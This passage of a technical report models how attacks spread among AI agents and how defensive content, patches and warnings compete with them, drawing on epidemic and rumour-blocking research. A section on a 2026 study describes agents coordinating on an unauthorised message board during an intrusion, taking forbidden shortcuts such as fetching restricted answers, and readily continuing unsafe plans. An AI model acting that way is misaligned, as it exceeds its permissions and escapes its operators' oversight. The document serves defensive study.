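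### Partial protection lets both survive

An agent can have a cure and an attack in the same memory file and act on both. Beutel and colleagues (2012), in *Interacting viruses in networks*, allowed for this by making protection partial. Let *h* be the leak, meaning the rate at which an agent that already holds one contagion catches the other, relative to an agent that holds neither. A leak of 0 is full protection, and a leak of 1 means that the two contagions ignore each other. If both are strong enough to survive alone, the weaker one (σ₂) survives beside the stronger one (σ₁) when

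*h* > (σ₁ − σ₂) / (σ₂(σ₁ − 1)).

For strengths of 6 and 4, the threshold is 0.1. Once the cure has settled in the example above, one sixth of the agents hold nothing and five sixths hold the cure, so an infected agent infects 4 × (⅙ + ⅚*h*) others. This number exceeds 1 when *h* is above 0.1. By the same equations, a cure that blocks 80 per cent of infections leaves the attack in 29 per cent of the agents permanently, and one that blocks 60 per cent leaves it in 51 per cent.

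The proof in Prakash's *Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks* (2012) covers only populations in which everyone is linked to everyone. For other networks, he conjectures that a leak of 1/σ₂, which would be 0.25 here, is always enough for the weaker contagion to survive.

### Permanent immunity rewards speed

Operators often patch an agent after an incident, so it may never catch the same attack again. Prakash and colleagues expected a similar winner-takes-all result for permanent immunity. One contagion usually wins in that case too, but the growth rate determines which one.

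*Competing epidemics on complex networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2011) models two diseases that each start from one person. Anyone who catches either disease passes it on for a fixed time and then becomes permanently immune to both. Both diseases grow exponentially at first. If one grows at half the rate of the other, it has reached only about 1,000 people when the faster one has reached a million. By the time the slower disease becomes common, most of the people it could have infected are immune. It can still cause an epidemic among the rest, but only if it is more likely than the faster one to pass along any given link in the course of an infection. On a simple random network, this also requires the faster disease to complete its cycle of infection and recovery at least twice as fast as the slower one.

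Under these rules, the outcome of the example reverses and the attack beats the cure. At the start, the attack grows at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per round and the cure at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In a large, well-mixed population, the attack would infect about 98 per cent of the agents, leaving too few for the cure to spread. No agent catches anything twice, so this figure is also the cumulative infection. For preventing first infections, how fast a cure spreads therefore matters more than how long agents keep it.

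The prediction is less reliable when the growth rates are close. In simulations with up to a million people, chance events in the first few steps sometimes gave the slower disease a lead it never lost. A head start can also keep the slower disease in front. Karrer and Newman calculate that if it grows 90 per cent as fast and starts with ten cases against one, the faster disease is sure to overtake it only in a population far larger than ten billion.

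### Rivals that use different links

An attack may travel by email while the warning against it spreads on a message board. Wei, Valler and colleagues, in *Competing memes propagation on networks*, describe a similar case in which a false rumour spreads on Twitter and the truth on Facebook. When the networks differ, comparing the contagions' strengths is not enough to tell which one survives, because one may reach agents that the other rarely does. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) points out that the contagion whose network has the smaller eigenvalue can even end up with far more of the population.

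Doshi, Mallick and Eun (2021), in *Competing Epidemics on Graphs*, replace the comparison with a test of invasion. They let one contagion settle alone, reduce the other's network to account for the agents already taken, and calculate the newcomer's strength on what remains. Both contagions survive if each has a strength above 1 as the newcomer. In one simulation on 103 nodes, one contagion had 239 links and a strength of about 12, while its rival had 716 links and a strength of about 6. Each had a strength of about 1.5 as the newcomer, and they coexisted. When Doshi and colleagues cut the rival's original strength to about 2.6, it died out.

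Some researchers argue that when links are two-way, at least one of two viable contagions can always invade the other. Ye, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, show that this need not hold when links can be one-way and differ in weight. For almost any network that one contagion uses, they can construct a second network for its rival such that neither can invade once the other is established. Either contagion can then win, depending on where and how widely each begins. They also built such a case from commuting data for 107 Italian provinces. One-way links are common among agents, since many can read a message board or a code repository that few write to. So a defender's cure that would win if released early can lose permanently if released late.

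### Warnings that lower the risk of infection

Epidemiologists model warnings as awareness that spreads from person to person and makes people harder to infect without curing anyone. In 2009, Funk and colleagues studied how this awareness affects epidemics. *On the dynamical interplay between awareness and epidemic spreading in multiplex networks* (Granell, Gómez and Arenas, 2013) works out how much awareness it takes to prevent an epidemic.

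In their model, infection spreads over physical contacts and awareness over online contacts between the same people. People become aware by hearing from someone who is aware or by falling ill, and later they forget. Awareness multiplies a person's chance of infection by a factor *g*, which is 0 if it protects completely. The disease can take hold only if its rate of transmission exceeds

recovery rate / Λ,

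where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the physical network after every link into person *i* has shrunk by the factor 1 − (1 − *g*)*a*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ is the chance that this person is aware.

The formula shows the limits of weak warnings. To prevent an outbreak of the attack of strength 4 in a population where everyone has equally many links, a warning must bring the attack's strength below 1. If the warning protects completely, more than 75 per cent of the agents must be aware at any time. A warning that only halves the chance of infection can't prevent an outbreak even if every agent is aware, because it brings the strength down only to 2. It would still reduce the number of agents infected.

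Awareness also has its own threshold. If people forget faster than they tell others, awareness dies out wherever there is no disease, *a*ᵢ is zero, and the disease takes hold as easily as it would without warnings. Granell and colleagues call the point where awareness begins to affect the outbreak threshold the meta-critical point. A warning that circulates only in reaction to infections may therefore make an outbreak smaller, but it can't raise the threshold for one. To raise it, the warning has to keep circulating when there are no infections, which is a problem for agents whose memory holds only what looks relevant.

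*The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2012) finds that local awareness, but not global awareness, can make an outbreak less likely. This would make sense if global awareness depends on how common the disease is overall, which is close to zero when an outbreak begins.

The spread of awareness changes the threshold only if agents both recover and forget. If infected agents never recover, any attack that can spread will eventually take hold. If aware agents never forget, they all end up aware, however slowly the warning travels. So if nobody resets infected agents, a warning can delay an attack but can't end it by itself.

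### How well the models fit AI agents

The cycle of infection, recovery and renewed susceptibility describes AI agents fairly well. An agent can lose an infection when its context ends, its album fills up or its owner restores an old copy of a file. It can lose a cure in the same ways. A cure in a file that the program loads at every start therefore has an advantage over one that exists only in a conversation, but an attack can use the same file.

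The fair-play assumption is harder to judge. Many agents run on the same few models, so they may be about equally easy to infect, which would bring them closer to the assumption than any human population. But their instructions, tools and memories differ. The theorems also assume constant rates, whereas one update to a shared model can change the rates for thousands of agents overnight, and an adaptive attacker changes them too.

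Full mutual protection is the least realistic assumption. Cowpox's cure could rely on a search that returned one image at a time, but a language model that reads its whole memory file gets the attack and the cure together, so some leak is likely. In the example, a leak of 10 per cent was enough for the attack to survive.

### An epidemic model with mutation

In September 2026, Tencent's Zhuque Lab published *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026), which presents an epidemic model designed to explain how misbehaviour spreads among agents when nobody has planted it. One motivating case is an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack.

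The first infection in this model is an accidental mutation, in which an agent working on a legitimate task hits on a forbidden shortcut, such as fetching restricted answers. The agent's underlying AI model does not change. A mutation may be very rare in any single decision but still likely to occur in a large population. If the chance is one in a million and the agents make a million independent decisions, the chance of at least one mutation is about 63 per cent. Shared prompts and models can make such failures cluster.

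Each working session of an agent is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. An exposed session has received an unsafe plan but has not yet acted on it or passed it on. An infected session recovers by correcting itself, or because someone quarantines or resets it. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a reset session is simply susceptible again. In the simplest case,

*R*₀ = *d* × *q*,

where *d* is the average number of sessions that receive the plan from one infected session before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts it. For a mixture of models, the calculation uses a table of how strongly each type infects each other type, and *R*₀ is the table's largest eigenvalue.

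Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested how readily agents adopt an unsafe plan in 20 scenarios that each offered a forbidden action. On normal tasks, the four main models took that action in 0 to 5 per cent of scenarios. The team then gave each model the record of a task in which the forbidden action was already the next step, and told it to continue. The rate rose to between 40 and 95 per cent, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the team asked for the same action directly.

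If these rates were values of *q*, an outbreak would need only one to two and a half recipients per infected session. But the records came from a model with weakened refusals and were presented as the agent's own unfinished work, which probably carries more authority than a colleague's message. The test did not measure whether agents pass the plan on or how quickly they recover, so it cannot be used to estimate *R*₀. It also did not produce a self-sustaining outbreak. A separate check showed that agents can be linked unintentionally. With the default settings of one popular testing tool, a program in one supposedly separate container could read data from another.

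In winner-takes-all, the weaker contagion disappears for good, but an attack that can arise by accident through mutation will return even after the cure wins. In the example with a cure of strength 6 and an attack of strength 4, each new case would infect an average of 0.67 others while the cure was in place, and the resulting chain would average three infected agents before it died out. If the defender had withdrawn the cure after the first victory, the next accidental attack would spread through a susceptible population at its full strength of 4.

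## Worms against patches: how many seeds a late start costs

Models of rival contagions mostly predict which one survives. A defender who has just discovered an attack also needs to know how much harder the delay has made it to catch up. If the attack and the defence spread equally fast, then each time the attack doubles before the defence is released, the defender needs twice as many seeds. Much of the research on this dates from the 2000s, after the worm Code Red had spread across the internet in hours and Slammer in minutes, and engineers wanted to know whether patches could ever catch up with them.

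### Counting the delay in doublings

Suppose the attack starts in one agent and grows at rate *a*, so that it holds eᵃᵗ agents at time *t*. The defender releases the defence at time *h* in *s* seeds, and it grows at rate *d*. From then on it holds *s* × eᵈ⁽ᵗ⁻ʰ⁾ agents. The two sides are level when *at* = ln *s* + *d*(*t* − *h*), which gives

*t* = (*dh* − ln *s*) / (*d* − *a*).

This applies when the defence spreads faster than the attack but starts later. Suppose the attack doubles once an hour, the defence doubles twice an hour, and the defence starts five hours late, when the attack has reached 32 agents. From a single seed, the defence catches up at hour 10, at 1,024 agents each. With four seeds, it catches up at hour 8, at 256 agents each. Releasing a single seed one hour sooner works equally well, because the defence doubles twice in that hour.

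A late defender gains little from a small advantage in speed. If the defence doubles only 1.1 times an hour, the formula shows it catching up with the attack at hour 55. But an attack that doubles every hour reaches a million agents in about 20 hours, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. By then there are no agents left for a patch or a warning to protect, and only a defence that also cures infected agents can help.

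If the attack and the patch spread at equal rates, the ratio between them never changes, so the defender has to match the attack's size when the patch is released. A defender who starts *k* doublings late needs 2ᵏ seeds, which is 16 for four doublings, 32 for five, and about 33,000 for fifteen.

If the defence spreads more slowly than the attack, extra seeds give it only a temporary lead. A defence that doubles every two hours and starts five hours late with 128 seeds is at first ahead by four to one, but the attack catches up at hour 9.

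### Drawing level still loses half the agents

*Competing first passage percolation on random regular graphs*, by Antunović, Dekel and colleagues (2011), examines this race on large random networks where every agent has the same number of links and keeps whichever content reaches it first. At equal speeds, the two sides divide the remaining agents in proportion to the free links they start with. A defender who plants 32 seeds against 32 infected agents therefore still loses about half the population. (The defender does get a small discount. Seeds scattered at random have all their links free, while infected agents have used some of theirs to infect each other. With ten links per agent, about 26 seeds match 32 infected agents.)

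A defence that also cures does better. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, give equations for a patch that spreads between computers, removes the worm and leaves them immune. If patch and worm are equally fast and contacts are random, the equations imply a cumulative infection of

1 − ln(1 + *r*) / *r*,

where *r* is the number of infected agents per seed at the time of release. For *r* = 1 this is 31 per cent, the same as for the cure released together with the attack in the earlier example of 100 agents. The table shows what a defender who is five doublings late can achieve in a large population.

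| Seeds | Infected at least once if the defence only protects | Infected at least once if it also cures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 89% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 16 | 67% | 45% |
| 32 | 50% | 31% |
| 64 | 33% | 19% |
| 128 | 20% | 11% |

From the second row on, each row requires either twice as many seeds as the row above or a release one doubling earlier. To keep cumulative infection to 5 per cent, the defender would need about 600 seeds without a cure and 300 with one.

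A faster defence improves these figures a great deal. It needs a time of about ln(*N*/*s*)/*d* to fill a population of *N* agents. If the attack holds *I* agents at the release, it grows in that time to roughly

*I* × (*N*/*s*) to the power *a*/*d*.

Antunović and colleagues prove this relationship for their networks, up to a constant factor. In a population of a million agents, a defence that starts with one seed and grows at twice the attack's rate would limit an attack that starts with 32 agents to about 32,000 agents, or 3 per cent of the population. If both grew at the same rate, the attack would take 97 per cent.

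### Where exponential growth stops

The exponential formulas do not account for the attack running out of targets. The error is small at first. When the formulas predict that 10 per cent of the population is infected, the S-shaped curve gives 9 per cent. But after 20 doublings in a population of a million, the formulas predict that everyone is infected, while the curve gives about half.

An attack can also slow its own spread. Slammer, which hit database servers in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003). At that pace it would have reached its 75,000 known victims in a little over two minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's copies competed for bandwidth. Slammer still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable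 machines within ten minutes. An attack among AI agents could run into similar limits, such as a cap on how many model calls an owner pays for.

The shape of the network matters even more. On a grid, where agents contact only their neighbours, each side can grow only at its edges, so a lead doesn't compound. Antunović and colleagues modelled a race in which one side spread faster and already held a fixed share of a large grid when the other started from a single point. The latecomer still ended up with a fixed share of the grid, however large the grid was. This would help a late attacker as much as a late defender.

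Networks with very large hubs are at the other extreme. *The winner takes it all* (Deijfen and van der Hofstad, 2013) analyses networks in which a few agents have an enormous number of links and content takes a random time to pass along each link. One side captures all but a handful of agents, and either side can win whatever their speeds, because the first to reach the hubs spreads from there too quickly for the other to catch up. Even a faster side with twice as many seeds can lose, although a large enough advantage in seeds does prevail. The result depends on the delays being random. For fixed delays, Deijfen and van der Hofstad mention ongoing work in which the faster side always seems to win. A defender who can choose the seeds can also place them at the hubs.

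### Passing patches between peers

A central server can send out a limited number of patches per hour, while every computer that passes a patch on adds capacity. Shakkottai and Srikant compare the two methods for a worm like Code Red, which had about 360,000 potential victims in July 2001. They estimate from measurements that central servers patched about 7,800 machines every 33 minutes, which is how long an infected machine initially took to infect another. For patches passed between peers, they assume that 25 machines are infected and 10 are patched when the patch is released.

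| Distribution | Most infected at once | Time of peak | Worm gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central servers | 230,000 | 7.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Between peers, as fast as the worm | 110,000 | 5.8 hours | 14 hours |
| Between peers, twice as fast | 1,800 | 2.7 hours | 5.3 hours |

The central servers patch machines at a constant rate, however far the worm has spread. Every 33 minutes they reach only about 2 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Early on, nearly all the machines they patch are still healthy, so the servers have almost no effect until most machines are infected. Faster servers hardly help unless their capacity is comparable to the size of the whole population.

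Doubling the speed at which the patch spreads between peers cuts peak infection by a factor of 60. According to the equations, about half of all machines are infected at some point if the patch spreads as fast as the worm, compared with 3,200 machines, less than 1 per cent, if it spreads twice as fast. If the faster patch protected machines but cured none, about 4,700 would be infected. Most of the reduction in infections therefore comes from the patch's speed, while the cure mainly shortens the infections that still occur.

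The figures for peers come from solving the model's equations, since nobody had built such a system. The comparison also uses low-capacity servers. The paper mentions elsewhere that only about 15,000 machines received the patch in eight hours, which would make the servers' capacity lower still. A few years later, central distribution had far more capacity. *Planet Scale Software Updates*, by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues (2006), analyses Microsoft's Windows Update, whose servers answered update checks from about 117 million internet addresses in one day. A defensive message to AI agents would be much smaller than a software patch, so server capacity should rarely delay it.

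Between peers, the outcome depends on the ratio *d*/*a*, so slowing the worm works as well as speeding up the patch. Shakkottai and Srikant suggest limiting how quickly a computer can open new connections. Among AI agents, a cap on messages to new contacts could also slow the defence if both spread by the same route. The ratio would then stay the same, but the cap would still help a late defender. If the attack would otherwise double five times before the defence is released, halving both rates would cut that to two and a half doublings, and the attack would hold about six agents at release instead of 32.

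### Waiting for a central patch

A computer gets a central patch only when it asks for one or a server contacts it, so the delay continues after the patch is released. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) studies a mixed system in which dedicated servers pass alerts to each other. Each alerted server filters out the worm's traffic, then makes patches and distributes them to machines in its own part of the network. The paper finds that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

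A simpler case, with one central patch that protects machines but doesn't cure them, shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose susceptible machines wait an average time *w* for the patch. As more of them receive it, the worm finds fewer targets and its growth rate falls from *a* towards zero. Added up over the whole period, the growth rate comes to at most *a* × *w*. An attack that began with one machine and had a head start of *h* therefore ends with at most

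eᵃ⁽ʰ⁺ʷ⁾

infected machines. This is the size it would have reached by growing freely for the head start plus the average wait. An hour's delay in writing the patch does exactly as much harm as an extra hour's average wait for delivery.

In data from Gkantsidis and colleagues, computers that were always on checked Windows Update every 18 to 22 hours, so they would have waited about ten hours on average for a new patch. According to Moore and colleagues, Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes. In ten hours they could have doubled 16 times, growing by a factor of about 75,000, which is enough to spread from a handful of machines to every vulnerable one. To limit growth after the patch's release to a factor of 100, the average wait would have had to be about four hours for Code Red and 56 seconds for Slammer.

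Only about 20 per cent of the computers were always on. Those that had missed a check while switched off requested updates five to ten minutes after they started. At its peak, Slammer probed more than 55 million of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses per second, or each address about once every 78 seconds on average. At that rate, the worm would probably have probed a vulnerable machine several times before the machine requested the patch.

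Peer-to-peer delivery doesn't shorten this wait by itself. In Gkantsidis and colleagues' simulations, it cut the load on the central servers by more than 90 per cent if computers uploaded as much as they downloaded. But the computers still asked for patches on the same schedule, so most would have been protected no sooner. To beat a worm, peers have to ask each other for patches often or send them without being asked. Sending them unasked requires recipients to trust patches they didn't request.

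In Vojnovic and Ganesh's system, the patch rate needed to keep infections below a given limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers. This is plausible because, if every alerted server alerts one more per round, doubling the number of servers adds only about one round. Vojnovic and Ganesh conclude that automatic patching is feasible as long as something limits how fast worms can scan for victims. AI agents could have a similar system if the companies that host them warned each other and each company then updated its own agents.

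### Detectors that shorten the head start

More detectors shorten the attack's head start, as they did for Cowpox. If a share *m* of the population can recognise the attack, the attack makes about 1/*m* attempts at random targets before it meets a detector, so doubling the number of detectors lets the defender start about one doubling of the infection earlier. Early detection takes many detectors. For a worm like Slammer with 85,000 potential victims, Shakkottai and Srikant calculate that a defender would have to monitor about 7,500 machines to notice the worm within 1.6 minutes, when it has infected about 11.

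Detectors can also serve as seeds. If the first detector to meet the attack immediately alerts all the others, and they all release the defence, then doubling the number of detectors doubles the seeds and halves the number of infected agents they face. The two sides start with equal numbers when the number of detectors is about the square root of the population, or 1,000 detectors among a million agents. Cowpox had no such alarm, so each of its defender agents had to wait until the attack or the cure reached it.

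Aspnes, Saia and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Worm Detection problem*, work out when alerts from scattered detectors can stop a worm that already holds ln *N* of a network's *N* machines, or about 14 in a million. Alerts travel only between machines that have agreed to accept them, while the worm can jump anywhere and knows the whole network except for the detectors' locations. They prove that the infected share of the network shrinks toward zero as the network grows if the worm less than doubles each round and the alerts' growth factor is at least twice the worm's. If the worm grows by half each round, the alerts must at least triple. This condition is stricter than in the simple race, where any speed advantage over the attack has the same effect. It is stricter partly because the proof allows for infected machines blocking alerts.

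### When timing beats coverage

A defender must often choose between releasing a defence now and waiting to plant it in more places. In the formula for the simple race, *h* and *s* appear only in the combination *dh* − ln *s*, so releasing the defence a time *x* sooner has the same effect as multiplying the number of seeds by eᵈˣ. Waiting helps only if it multiplies the number of seeds by more than the defence would have grown in that time.

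Suppose waiting an hour would let the defender plant 100 seeds instead of 10. If the defence doubles every 37 minutes, as Code Red did, 10 seeds released immediately would only triple in that hour, so waiting is better. A defence as fast as Slammer would grow tenfold in 28 seconds, so the defender should release it at once. The slower the defence spreads, the more its initial coverage matters, and a patch that doesn't spread depends entirely on that coverage.

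Coverage is also the only protection against an attack that finishes before anyone can respond. Many sites began to filter Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues note that the earliest filters came long after almost all vulnerable machines were infected. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, but too few servers had installed it. Later data from Windows Update suggest how much the default setting matters. In Gkantsidis and colleagues' sample, the share of users with the latest patches rose from under 5 per cent to over 90 per cent after Windows began checking for updates automatically by default.

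Patching agents before an attack also gives defenders more time. If half of all agents already have a working patch, the attack reaches a susceptible agent only half as often and grows half as fast. In the time five doublings would otherwise have taken, it doubles only two and a half times.

Whether a central patch gains more from speed or from wider reach depends on which is larger, the number of agents the attack infects before the patch arrives, eᵃ⁽ʰ⁺ʷ⁾, or the number the patch never reaches. Cohen's estimate for Morris II, 20 new victims per infected email assistant within one to three days, gives rough numbers for AI agents. If the infections are spread evenly over that time, the worm doubles every 50 minutes to two and a half hours. An average wait of ten hours would then multiply the infections by between 16 and about 4,000. Suppose the worm has infected ten of a million assistants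 when the patch comes out, and a fifth of the million have owners who never install it. The wait would lead to at most about 40,000 infections, while most of the 200,000 unpatched assistants would eventually catch the worm however quickly the others were patched.

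## Rumour blocking: where to plant the defensive content

The formulas for a race between a worm and a patch include the number of seeds but not their location. On a real network, one well-placed seed can save more agents than a hundred badly placed ones. Researchers who study social networks call the choice of seeds rumour blocking, or influence blocking. A rumour has started from known people, and a defender chooses *k* others to spread the truth so that the rumour reaches as few people as possible. Among AI agents, the attack is the rumour and the defensive content is the truth. The best seeds depend on where the attack started and how long ago, so a rule that ignores both, such as seeding the agents with the most links, can fail to save any agents.

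### How the models work

Most of this research uses one of two models. In the independent cascade model, an agent that takes up some content gets one chance, in the next step, to pass it to each neighbour that holds nothing yet. Each link has a probability that the attempt succeeds. This model suits an emailed worm, where a single message either works or doesn't.

In the linear threshold model, each agent gives its neighbours weights that add up to at most 1, and draws a random threshold between 0 and 1. The agent adopts the content once the combined weight of the neighbours that hold it reaches that threshold. This is closer to how an agent starts to believe a claim after several colleagues have repeated it.

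In both models, an agent keeps whichever content reaches it first. The defensive content can therefore protect susceptible agents but, unlike Cowpox's cure, can't convert infected ones.

The models also need a rule for ties, when the truth and the rumour reach an agent in the same step. *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi) lets the truth win. *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (He, Song and colleagues, 2011) lets the rumour win, because people tend to give negative information more weight. Nobody knows which rule fits AI agents better, and the choice can matter a good deal.

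### How the best seed changes with the head start

Suppose 36 agents form two clusters joined by a gateway agent. The first cluster has 20 agents, including the source of the attack and a lead agent linked to the other 19. The source is also linked to four other colleagues. The second cluster has a lead agent and 14 colleagues linked only to that lead. The gateway links the two lead agents, so the first lead has 20 links, the most of any agent.

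If every link always passes content on and there is no defence, the attack infects every agent. It reaches the busiest agent and the source's four colleagues in step 1, the gateway and the rest of the first cluster in step 2, the second lead agent in step 3, and that agent's colleagues in step 4.

The defender has one seed. If ties go to the attack, the seed saves an agent when

head start + distance from the seed < distance from the source.

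The table shows how many agents each choice saves. The figures in brackets apply if ties go to the defence.

| Head start | Seed the busiest agent | Seed the gateway | Seed the second lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 31 (35) | 16 (31) | 16 (16) |
| 1 step | 0 (31) | 16 (16) | 15 (16) |
| 2 steps | 0 (0) | 0 (16) | 15 (15) |

If the defender starts at the same time as the attack and ties go to the attack, the busiest agent is by far the best seed, saving every agent except the source and its four colleagues. If the defender starts one step later, seeding the busiest agent saves no one, because the attack reaches it at the same moment. Seeding the gateway still saves the gateway and the whole second cluster. After two steps the attack has reached the gateway too, and the defender should seed the second lead agent. After three steps, a seed can save only itself.

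A late defender therefore has to give up the agents near the source and protect the next bottleneck the attack hasn't reached. Changing which content wins ties has exactly the same effect here as changing the head start by one step, since the bracketed figures for each head start match the unbracketed ones for a head start one step shorter. A defender who doesn't know which content wins ties can plan for the worse case by assuming the attack does.

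### Choosing seeds one at a time

In a large network, nobody can compare every possible set of seeds. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 seeds from 1,000 agents. Budak and colleagues consider a rumour that starts from one person, which the defender detects some steps later. They prove that finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

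The usual alternative is a greedy algorithm, which first picks the seed that would save the most agents on its own, then repeatedly adds the seed that would save the most additional agents. This doesn't always find the best set. Suppose we can choose two of three candidates. The first would save agents 1 to 5, the second agents 6 to 10, and the third agents 3 to 8. The greedy algorithm picks the third candidate first because it saves six agents. Either of the others then adds only two, for a total of eight, although the first two together would have saved all ten.

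The loss is limited if the number of agents saved is submodular, meaning that a further seed never adds more than it would have added to a smaller set. Suppose the best *k* seeds would save 100 agents. At any point, at least one of those *k* seeds would close at least 1/*k* of the gap between the number saved so far and 100. The greedy algorithm picks a seed that is at least as good. After *k* picks, the remaining gap is therefore at most

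100 × (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ,

which is always less than 100/e, or about 37. The greedy choice saves at least 63 agents, or a share of 1 − 1/e of the best possible result. In practice the guarantee is slightly weaker, because the algorithm has to estimate the number saved from simulations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation while Effectively Raising Awareness in Social Networks*, prove for a related model that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty.

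In Budak and colleagues' independent cascade model, the number of people saved from the rumour is submodular if people always pass on the truth, or if truth and rumour have the same chance of crossing any given link. It isn't submodular if those chances can differ freely.

Suppose an attack can reach an agent through either of two colleagues, and both would pass on the attack but not the defensive content. Seeding one colleague with defensive content saves only that colleague, because the attack still reaches the third agent through the other. Seeding both saves all three, so returns increase: the first seed saves one agent and the second saves two more. If the defensive content could cross the same links as the attack, the first seed would also have saved the third agent, because the defensive content would have reached it before the attack did.

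He and colleagues show that the linear threshold model avoids this problem, even when the rumour and the truth differ in strength. Their proof replaces the random thresholds with an equivalent random draw, in which each agent picks in advance at most one neighbour from which it will accept the rumour and at most one from which it will accept the truth. The rumour can then reach each agent by only one path, so blocking it anywhere on that path protects the agent.

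The guarantee holds for minimising the attack but not for maximising the spread of the defence. He et al. point out that an earlier study, using nearly the same model, found that the truth's reach is not submodular. One seed may block the rumour from a group of people without reaching them, and a second seed can then win them over. A defender who wants to limit infections should therefore count infections avoided rather than agents that end up with the defensive content.

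### Why the busiest people may be useless

On regional Facebook networks, Budak and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with rules that need less computation, including one that picks the people with the most links. In most cases, those rules did about as well.

He et al. found the opposite for the best-connected people. They used a network of mobile phone users in a Chinese city and two networks of physicists who had written papers together, with up to 37,000 people. Giving the defensive content to the best-connected people who hadn't started the rumour had essentially no blocking effect, even with 200 seeds. This held whether the rumour started from the best-connected people or from random ones. Random seeds did no better. He et al. attribute these results to both rules ignoring where the rumour started, which they say the defender has to know.

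Differences in the networks and the rules of the race probably explain much of the disagreement. Budak and colleagues describe their Facebook networks as close-knit, so a well-connected person is likely to be near any source, and under their rules the truth wins ties. In He and colleagues' tests, the rumour wins ties and starts from dozens or hundreds of people at once. In the two-cluster example, a single step was enough to make the busiest agent useless.

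A simple rule that does use the rumour's source is to seed the source's immediate neighbours. In a part of the phone network with 1,000 people, a rumour that started from 50 people would have reached about 70 others. With 130 seeds, the method proposed by He and colleagues saved all 70, while the neighbour rule saved about 40. The neighbour rule came much closer to their method when the rumour was weak, because a weak rumour rarely gets past the first few people. A strong rumour spread around the protected neighbours.

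Network size matters as well. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) compares methods on an email network of 1,005 people and a file-sharing network of 26,518 computers. In the independent cascade runs with 40 seeds on the email network, the rumour reached 40 people under the neighbour rule and 35 under a method called RPS. On the file-sharing network, it reached about 2,200 computers under the neighbour rule and 1,030 under RPS. Increasing the number of seeds from 10 to 50 on the file-sharing network cut the rumour's reach by 8 per cent under the neighbour rule and 38 per cent under RPS.

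Even good placement can require many seeds. He and colleagues measured how many their method needed to cut a rumour's reach by about 90 per cent in one of the physicists' networks when both sides started at the same time.

| People who start the rumour | Reach without defence | Seeds used | Reach with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 23 | 7 |
| 10 | 213 | 199 | 21 |
| 50 | 964 | 926 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 5,836 | 1,000 (the limit) | 4,846 |

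With a single source, each seed saved about three people. In the other rows, each saved only about one on average, probably often the seed itself. The tie rule helps explain this. A person the rumour would reach in the first step can be safe only as a seed, because truth sent by anyone else arrives too late to win. Under these conditions, the defence worked more like patching people one at a time than like a defensive cascade.

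### Finding the seeds in time

The time needed to choose the seeds adds to the attack's head start. On a network of 5,000 people, He and colleagues' greedy algorithm took more than five hours to choose 200 seeds. A faster method, CLDAG, took one minute and blocked the rumour equally well. For each person, CLDAG includes only those whose influence on that person is at least 1 per cent, and arranges them so that influence never runs in a circle. It can then calculate the chance that the rumour arrives first without running thousands of simulations.

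*An Efficient Randomized Algorithm for Rumor Blocking in Online Social Networks* (Tong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) works backwards from possible victims instead. It uses the independent cascade model, with both contents equally likely to pass along any given link, and assumes that a person reached by both at once accepts the rumour. The algorithm picks a random person and traces back, one step at a time, who could have passed something on to them, drawing at random whether the content would have got through each link. It stops when it reaches a source of the rumour or runs out of people. If it reaches a source, everyone found in earlier steps is closer to the victim than the rumour is, so planting the defensive content with any of them would have saved the victim. After a few hundred thousand traces, the algorithm greedily picks the *k* people who appear in the most traces.

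The same traces can be used to judge any set of seeds, whereas ordinary simulations must be rerun for each set. On a network of about 7,000 Wikipedia users, this method chose 20 seeds in a third of a second, while the simulation-based greedy algorithm took nearly 14 hours. The method took at most 42 seconds on a YouTube network of 1.1 million people. In one test on the review site Epinions, which had 75,000 users, 20 seeds saved about 2,000 people, compared with about 500 under the neighbour rule. That is about 100 people per seed, far more than in He and colleagues' tests, so the value of a seed depends heavily on the network and on how far content travels.

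The formal guarantee for this algorithm is much less informative than the experiments. At the settings Tong and colleagues used, the algorithm is guaranteed to achieve about 53 per cent of the best possible result, but that result counts everyone who escapes the rumour, including people who were never in danger. In one of the Wikipedia tests, the rumour reached only 410 people without any defence, so doing nothing left about 94 per cent of the users unharmed and easily met the guarantee. The guarantee from He and colleagues counts only the people the defence saves.

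### Several defenders without a common plan

AI agents belong to many owners, so several defenders may respond to the same attack. *Distributed Rumor Blocking with Multiple Positive Cascades* (Tong, Wu and Du, 2017) studies what happens when each defender chooses seeds independently. In the model, a person contacts one neighbour per step, as in private messaging. Each defender tries to maximise the number of people saved by its own seeds, given the other defenders' seeds. The defenders reach an equilibrium when none can improve its own result by switching seeds.

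At any such equilibrium, at least half as many people escape the rumour as under the best joint plan. If each defender uses the greedy algorithm, which finds only an approximately best response, the bound falls to (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39 per cent. The bound of one half also holds if defenders can't tell the rumour from other messages and try to spread their own as widely as possible.

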